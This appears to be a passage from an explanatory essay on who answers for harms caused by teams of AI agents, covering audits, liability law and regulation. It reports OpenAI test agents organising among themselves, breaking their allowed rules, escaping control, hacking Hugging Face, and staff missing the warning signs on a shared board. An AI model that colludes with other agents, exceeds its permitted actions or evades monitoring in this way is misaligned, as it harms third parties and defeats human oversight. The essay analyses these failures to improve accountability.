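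An audit of declared roles would have missed different things. The agents' instructions specified which weakness each agent was allowed to use, so an auditor could have found that hundreds of them had broken this rule. But the auditor would have reached the same verdict on an agent that directed others as on one that copied a single trick. The declared roles didn't include coordinator or recruiter, so the auditor would have had no reason from the list to look for either.

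The board would have been excellent evidence for a commitment audit, because the agents recorded assignments, promises and vetoes on it. But it would have been risky to judge the agents by the board's own rules, under which an agent that ruined its own run as promised had done its duty. OpenAI had given that agent its task, and no other agent was entitled to release it. An auditor who finds a promise between agents therefore also has to ask whether they were free to make it.

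Seeing the board did not ensure that staff understood its significance. OpenAI reports that one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents using an improvised board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a further incident on 5 July did not realise what the board meant, and cybersecurity tests resumed two days later.

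OpenAI has since set clearer duties for its staff. The most serious alerts now page someone at any hour, and teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. But it improved that monitoring with this incident in mind, so this is weaker evidence of how well it would detect an organisation that works differently.

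An auditor can look for undeclared organisations by listing which agents exchanged messages or files and comparing the list with the links the design allows. In the refund team, for example, the two eligibility agents are supposed to work separately. If the log shows them leaving notes for each other in the customer database, the auditor should read those notes before treating their reports as independent.

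## Which people and companies answer for what the agents did?

OpenAI's agents had coordinators, recruiters and rules of their own, but Hugging Face could not recover money from any of them. The US law firm Dickinson Wright writes in its commentary *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that nobody can sue, fine or jail an AI agent, so the law has to hold a person or a company responsible instead. The candidates are the developer that trained the model, the vendor that turned it into a product, the business that gave the agent credentials and a task, and the employee who started the agent, sometimes without the business knowing.

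Suppose an auditor has shown that the shop's paying agent breached its duty. Someone still has to explain the payment to the shop's owner, someone has to bear the $900 loss, and someone has to keep it from happening again. The head of customer service might give the explanation. The loss might fall on the shop or, depending on the contract, on the company that supplied the agent. Perhaps only the supplier's engineers can change how the agent treats silence.

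In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues want every agent to have a responsible party who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the safeguards around it. An organisation can identify the faulty agent but still not find that party, for instance if its records don't show whom the agent was working for. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, such as the system's owner or the person who approves its use, so that it doesn't depend on finding a single culprit afterwards.

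### One party answers for everything

The simplest arrangement makes one party answer for whatever the agents do, and the law already tends to put that responsibility on companies that use AI. Dickinson Wright cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Nearly every US state also has a statute under which a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind its user even if no person reviewed the deal. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a wrong answer its website chatbot gave a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot itself was responsible.

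This is convenient for customers. If the shop wrongly refuses a refund, the customer can complain to the shop without knowing which of six agents made the mistake or who built that agent.

Making a single employee answer for everything is harder to defend. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a US Senate hearing that agents work so fast and in such volume that people often can't supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Reid and colleagues describe how people who have to supervise agents anyway come to trust the automated output, approve requests by reflex and gradually lose the skills they need to notice mistakes.

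It is fair to hold a named person responsible for the agents only if that person has enough time to review their work and the power to stop them. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how many reviews each person does and adding known errors to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. If the head of customer service misses most of the planted errors, the shop's agents have little supervision, even though someone is named as responsible for them.

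### Responsibility follows control

Another approach divides responsibility among the model's maker, the company that built the team and the user, according to what each controlled. For example, if the company that built the team wrote code that makes the paying agent release the money after ten minutes without a reply, that company should answer for the payment. If the shop chose that setting from a menu, the shop should answer for it. If the instructions and the code both told the agent to wait and the model paid anyway, some responsibility moves to the model's maker, although whoever gave the model access to the bank account without a hard limit would still have to account for that decision.

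The advantage of holding suppliers responsible is that the costs fall on those who can fix the problem. US courts have shown some openness to this. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court allowed a job applicant to argue that a company selling AI hiring software can be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent.

But contracts don't always assign responsibility to the party with control. Dickinson Wright reports that the updated commercial terms of one of the biggest AI providers, like the supplier terms above, make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause doesn't enable the shop to retrain the model, and it would not normally bind a third party who never signed it.

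### Can the team itself be to blame?

Courts treat a company as a legal person, separate from its employees. Perhaps a team of agents could have a similar status. List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that some organised groups are agents in their own right, because we can't make good sense of what firms and states do without ascribing goals to them. List reasons that if we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have provisional grounds for believing it has that property.

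An agent in this sense represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on these representations. Software can meet these conditions too, so List thinks philosophers' work on companies can help with AI. But cooperation alone does not create a group agent. When workers strike together, the agents are still the individual workers.

The refund team probably fails List's test, because the six agents and the way the paying agent treated silence fully explain the 900-dollar payment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a harder case, because they divided up work and some of them referred to a "collective". But individual agents' wish to pass their own test explains much of what they did, so they look more like List's strikers than like a firm.

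Being an agent is also not enough to deserve blame. List distinguishes intentional agents, which pursue goals, from moral agents, which meet a more demanding standard. He tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, could become responsible moral agents under certain conditions. For high-stakes uses, he wants regulators to require developers to build systems that are moral agents, to require an arrangement that transfers liability to another party, or both. Today, a shop could arrange only the transfer of liability, for example through its contracts.

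In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, the philosopher David Storrs-Fox considers groups that contain both people and AI agents. He starts from a British scandal in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk. This is another case of many hands, and in his view only the group, here the British state, is fully culpable for the catastrophe.

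Storrs-Fox argues that a group can be culpable because its human members can grasp moral matters. He assumes that AI agents cannot, at least for now. He therefore concludes that a group of people and AI agents is culpable for an action only if people played an appropriate part in bringing it about, though he leaves open exactly what that part is.

Storrs-Fox argues against ignoring the AI agents and blaming the people in the group as a group of their own, comparing those people to the left-handed employees of a company. The left-handed employees are not a group agent, because as a group they have no goals or actions apart from the company's. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI would not turn the left-handed ones into a group agent.

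The head of customer service was asleep when the shop's team paid the 900 dollars. On this view, the shop may not be culpable for that payment, although it could be for the decision to let the team pay large refunds overnight, because people made that decision. Awkwardly, a company could then reduce its culpability for particular actions by removing people from them. Storrs-Fox concludes that regulators and company leaders should make sure people are in the right places, and that AI agents should as far as possible act only as members of mixed groups of people and agents.

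Blaming a system can also shield the people who built it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI described its agents as able to "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That may well be accurate, but people decided which models to test, how well to isolate them and who would watch them, and those decisions can still lead to an attack that nobody ordered.

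Storrs-Fox avoids the worst of this problem because he would hold the group responsible in addition to individuals, and thinks it appropriate to blame many of the people in the blood scandal for their own parts in it. The problem is more serious for a team of only AI agents. The team has no money to compensate anyone, so making it liable would leave victims with nothing unless someone else had to pay. Treating the company and its agents together as the group therefore makes more sense.

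### What the law forbids and requires

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, applies to lawsuits against defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars them from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI agent acted on its own, but it does not make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. If a customer sued the shop in California, for example, the shop could argue that the paying agent's supplier had concealed how the agent treats silence.

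The European Union's AI Act instead imposes duties before anything goes wrong. It divides them between the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. For high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, Article 12 requires automatic logging, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people supervise the system and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

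These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They would probably not cover the shop even then, because handling refunds is not among the Act's high-risk uses. A bank whose agents decide on loans would have to comply.

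The Act also fits poorly when a team's agents come from several companies. Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, explains that when an agent calls another provider's tool at runtime, no single company can see the whole chain of decisions. The deployer may not even know which agents worked on its behalf. The deployer's duty to keep logs would not help much, since it covers only the logs under its control.

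The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. According to Dickinson Wright, the main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to people who act intentionally or knowingly. That is hard to show for a company that did not know its agent was breaking into anything. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would close part of this gap.

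MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would make operators liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be both criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators or developers.

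The developer's test is clearer than the operator's, because a court can compare a company's safeguards with what the company knew. In the operator's test, recklessness seems to describe the agent. Recklessness normally means consciously taking an unjustified risk, so courts would have to decide what that means for a program. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was both developer and operator, so prosecutors could have tried either test. The bill deals only with hacking and would not help with a wrong refund. It is also still a proposal, and MeriTalk notes that President Trump has repeatedly rejected additional regulation of AI.

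### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

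The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which means that it affects a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires the state to show which of about 700 agents did what.

California's suit seeks an explanation, money and changes from OpenAI. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It also wants a court order that would force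 the company to change how it works.

The order would probably matter more than the penalties. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties for the two OpenAI companies named in the suit would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every unauthorised action separately. IBTimes UK cautions that the 80 cases are OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks.

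CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This reply could hurt the company's case, because a problem that every lab knows about is easier to foresee. It works better as an argument for industry-wide rules than as a defense. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

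AB 316 leaves open arguments about foreseeability, so it would not settle this dispute even if it applies to a suit brought by the state. A suit against a company can also name its managers personally. Dickinson Wright reports that Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

### A refund handled by three companies

OpenAI built, ran and supervised all the agents in the attack, so it is the obvious defendant. Suppose instead that the shop replaces its own team of agents with an orchestrator rented from a company called Alder. When a refund request arrives, the orchestrator searches a public directory and selects an eligibility agent built by Birch. Birch's agent then calls a payment agent built by Cedar.

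Birch's agent reports that the claim is "authorised", which in Birch's documentation means that the customer may file it and someone still has to review it. Cedar's agent takes the word as permission to pay, and 900 dollars goes to a customer with no right to a refund. Both agents work as documented, and no person chose to combine them. Reid and colleagues warn that a field labelled "authorised" can mean different things to two organisations without either agent noticing.

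Srinivasan considers three legal approaches to such cases, the first of which comes from product liability. Courts have begun to allow product liability claims against AI companies to proceed, and Hawley wants developers to face the same standards as other manufacturers. The maker of a sound component is usually not liable for a defect in the finished product, but the company that assembles the product may be. This rule assumes that someone chose the components beforehand. Alder can say that it never selected Birch or Cedar, and Birch and Cedar can say that their agents had no defect. Product liability also rarely covers purely financial losses, so the shop would probably rely on its contracts. In a pharmacy, however, the same mismatch could release the wrong medicine.

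Another approach treats the agents like employees, whose employer answers for what they do at work. Srinivasan argues that this requires a principal who authorised the specific action, and that nobody did so here. That requirement is too strict, since employers can be liable for things they never authorised, or even prohibited, if an employee did them as part of the job. The more serious problem is that it is unclear who the employer is, because Cedar's agent was working for Cedar, which built it, for Birch, whose agent called it, and for the shop, whose money it paid out. The approach also fails if the law treats a program as only an instrument, because an instrument cannot be an employee.

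Under joint liability, a court can hold several companies responsible for the same harm. Joint liability fits the facts best, but the shop would have to show what each company contributed. If the agents kept no record of what they sent one another, Birch could claim that its agent had reported "authorised, pending review", and the shop could not disprove it.

AB 316 bars every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI system from blaming the AI, which would cover all three companies and the shop. Srinivasan also writes that the law doesn't specify which of several companies is barred, but the text seems clear on this point. The law doesn't settle how to divide the loss once each of them blames the others.

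### Would logs at every handover help?

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another. The entry would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. A common identity standard would let a court trace each agent to its developer. Srinivasan also wants legislators to set rules for dividing liability, and offers three options:

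- Joint and several liability would let the shop recover the whole 900 dollars from any of the liable companies, which would then settle the shares among themselves.
- Proportional fault would make each company pay only its own share, so a court would first have to calculate the shares.
- A presumption would hold the orchestrator's developer, Alder, primarily responsible unless it could show otherwise.

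In the three-company refund, the log would settle the factual dispute by showing that Birch's agent sent the word "authorised" and that the payment followed. A court would still need a rule for dividing the loss, because the log would not show whose meaning of the word should count. This is a good reason to adopt the proposals together.

The presumption against the orchestrator's developer seems most useful when the evidence is poor. It would give Alder a reason to limit which agents its orchestrator can select and to refuse those that keep no logs, which Alder is well placed to do. The presumption would be harsh if Alder had checked both agents carefully, but Alder could then use the logs to rebut it.

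The proposed entry should also name the business that configured the agent and gave it access to money, because the mistake may be in a setting rather than in anything the developer built. False entries and personal data would still be problems.

A separate bill would address the problem earlier by giving users a say over who joins the chain. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, an earlier draft would forbid providers of the agents it covers to hand a user's authority to other agents without the user's specific consent, and would require real-time records that the user can review. Under such a rule, the shop would at least have known that Birch and Cedar were involved. However, users who receive many consent requests may soon approve them without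 reading them.

Teams like this one are not yet common. Reid and colleagues consulted people in industry and found that organisations rarely design systems in which agents coordinate with one another, apart from coding tools that start their own helper agents. In customer service, one agent often just passes the whole case to another. The evidence therefore does not yet fully support Srinivasan's claim that practice has already outgrown the law. Still, requiring logs before companies build these systems is cheaper than adding them later.

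### How far one organisation's control reaches

Governments have begun to publish guidance on agents. Srinivasan mentions a framework that Singapore launched in January 2026, the first from any government specifically for agentic systems, and work by the US standards agency NIST on identifying agents and what they are allowed to do. The Australian report examines in the most detail who can act when agents belong to different organisations. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote it for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the report does not commit the government to any policy.

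Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that interact.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Why it may be impossible to find who is responsible | Who can fix this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | Agents share accounts, or nobody records whom they served | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations that accept common rules | Each keeps its own log, and nobody can join the logs together | The organisations jointly, or the platform that sets the rules |
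| Open environments | No central authority | Nobody can make every agent carry a verifiable identity | Each organisation for its own agents, and public infrastructure for the rest |

The shop's original team is in the first tier, but it may not stay there. If a customer sends an AI agent to request a refund, the system includes an agent the shop does not control, and problems from the other two tiers can appear. The shop might not notice, because the request could look like one from a person.

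The refund through Alder, Birch and Cedar would belong in the second tier if the companies had agreed on common rules. Reid and colleagues suggest that such an agreement define terms like "authorise payment", divide liability and set out how to resolve disputes. Each company would also sign the record of what its agents did, so it couldn't disown the record later.

One of their examples shows why the agreement has to exist before anything goes wrong. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend 20,000 dollars on servers, then realises that it meant 10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start of several days of negotiation, agrees to a price above the new limit. The mistake is in the buyer's own system, but the seller has a deal and may already have acted on it, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period,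 or a second check just before the purchase, could have prevented the loss.

If Alder's orchestrator picks agents from a public directory and no common rules bind them, the refund belongs in the third tier, where the shop may be unable to find anyone to hold responsible. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. An agent that loses its reputation there could return under a new name. Reid and colleagues advise organisations in this tier to treat every outside agent as untrusted and to limit what their own agents can do. The shop could limit its orchestrator to using agents from companies that have signed its terms.
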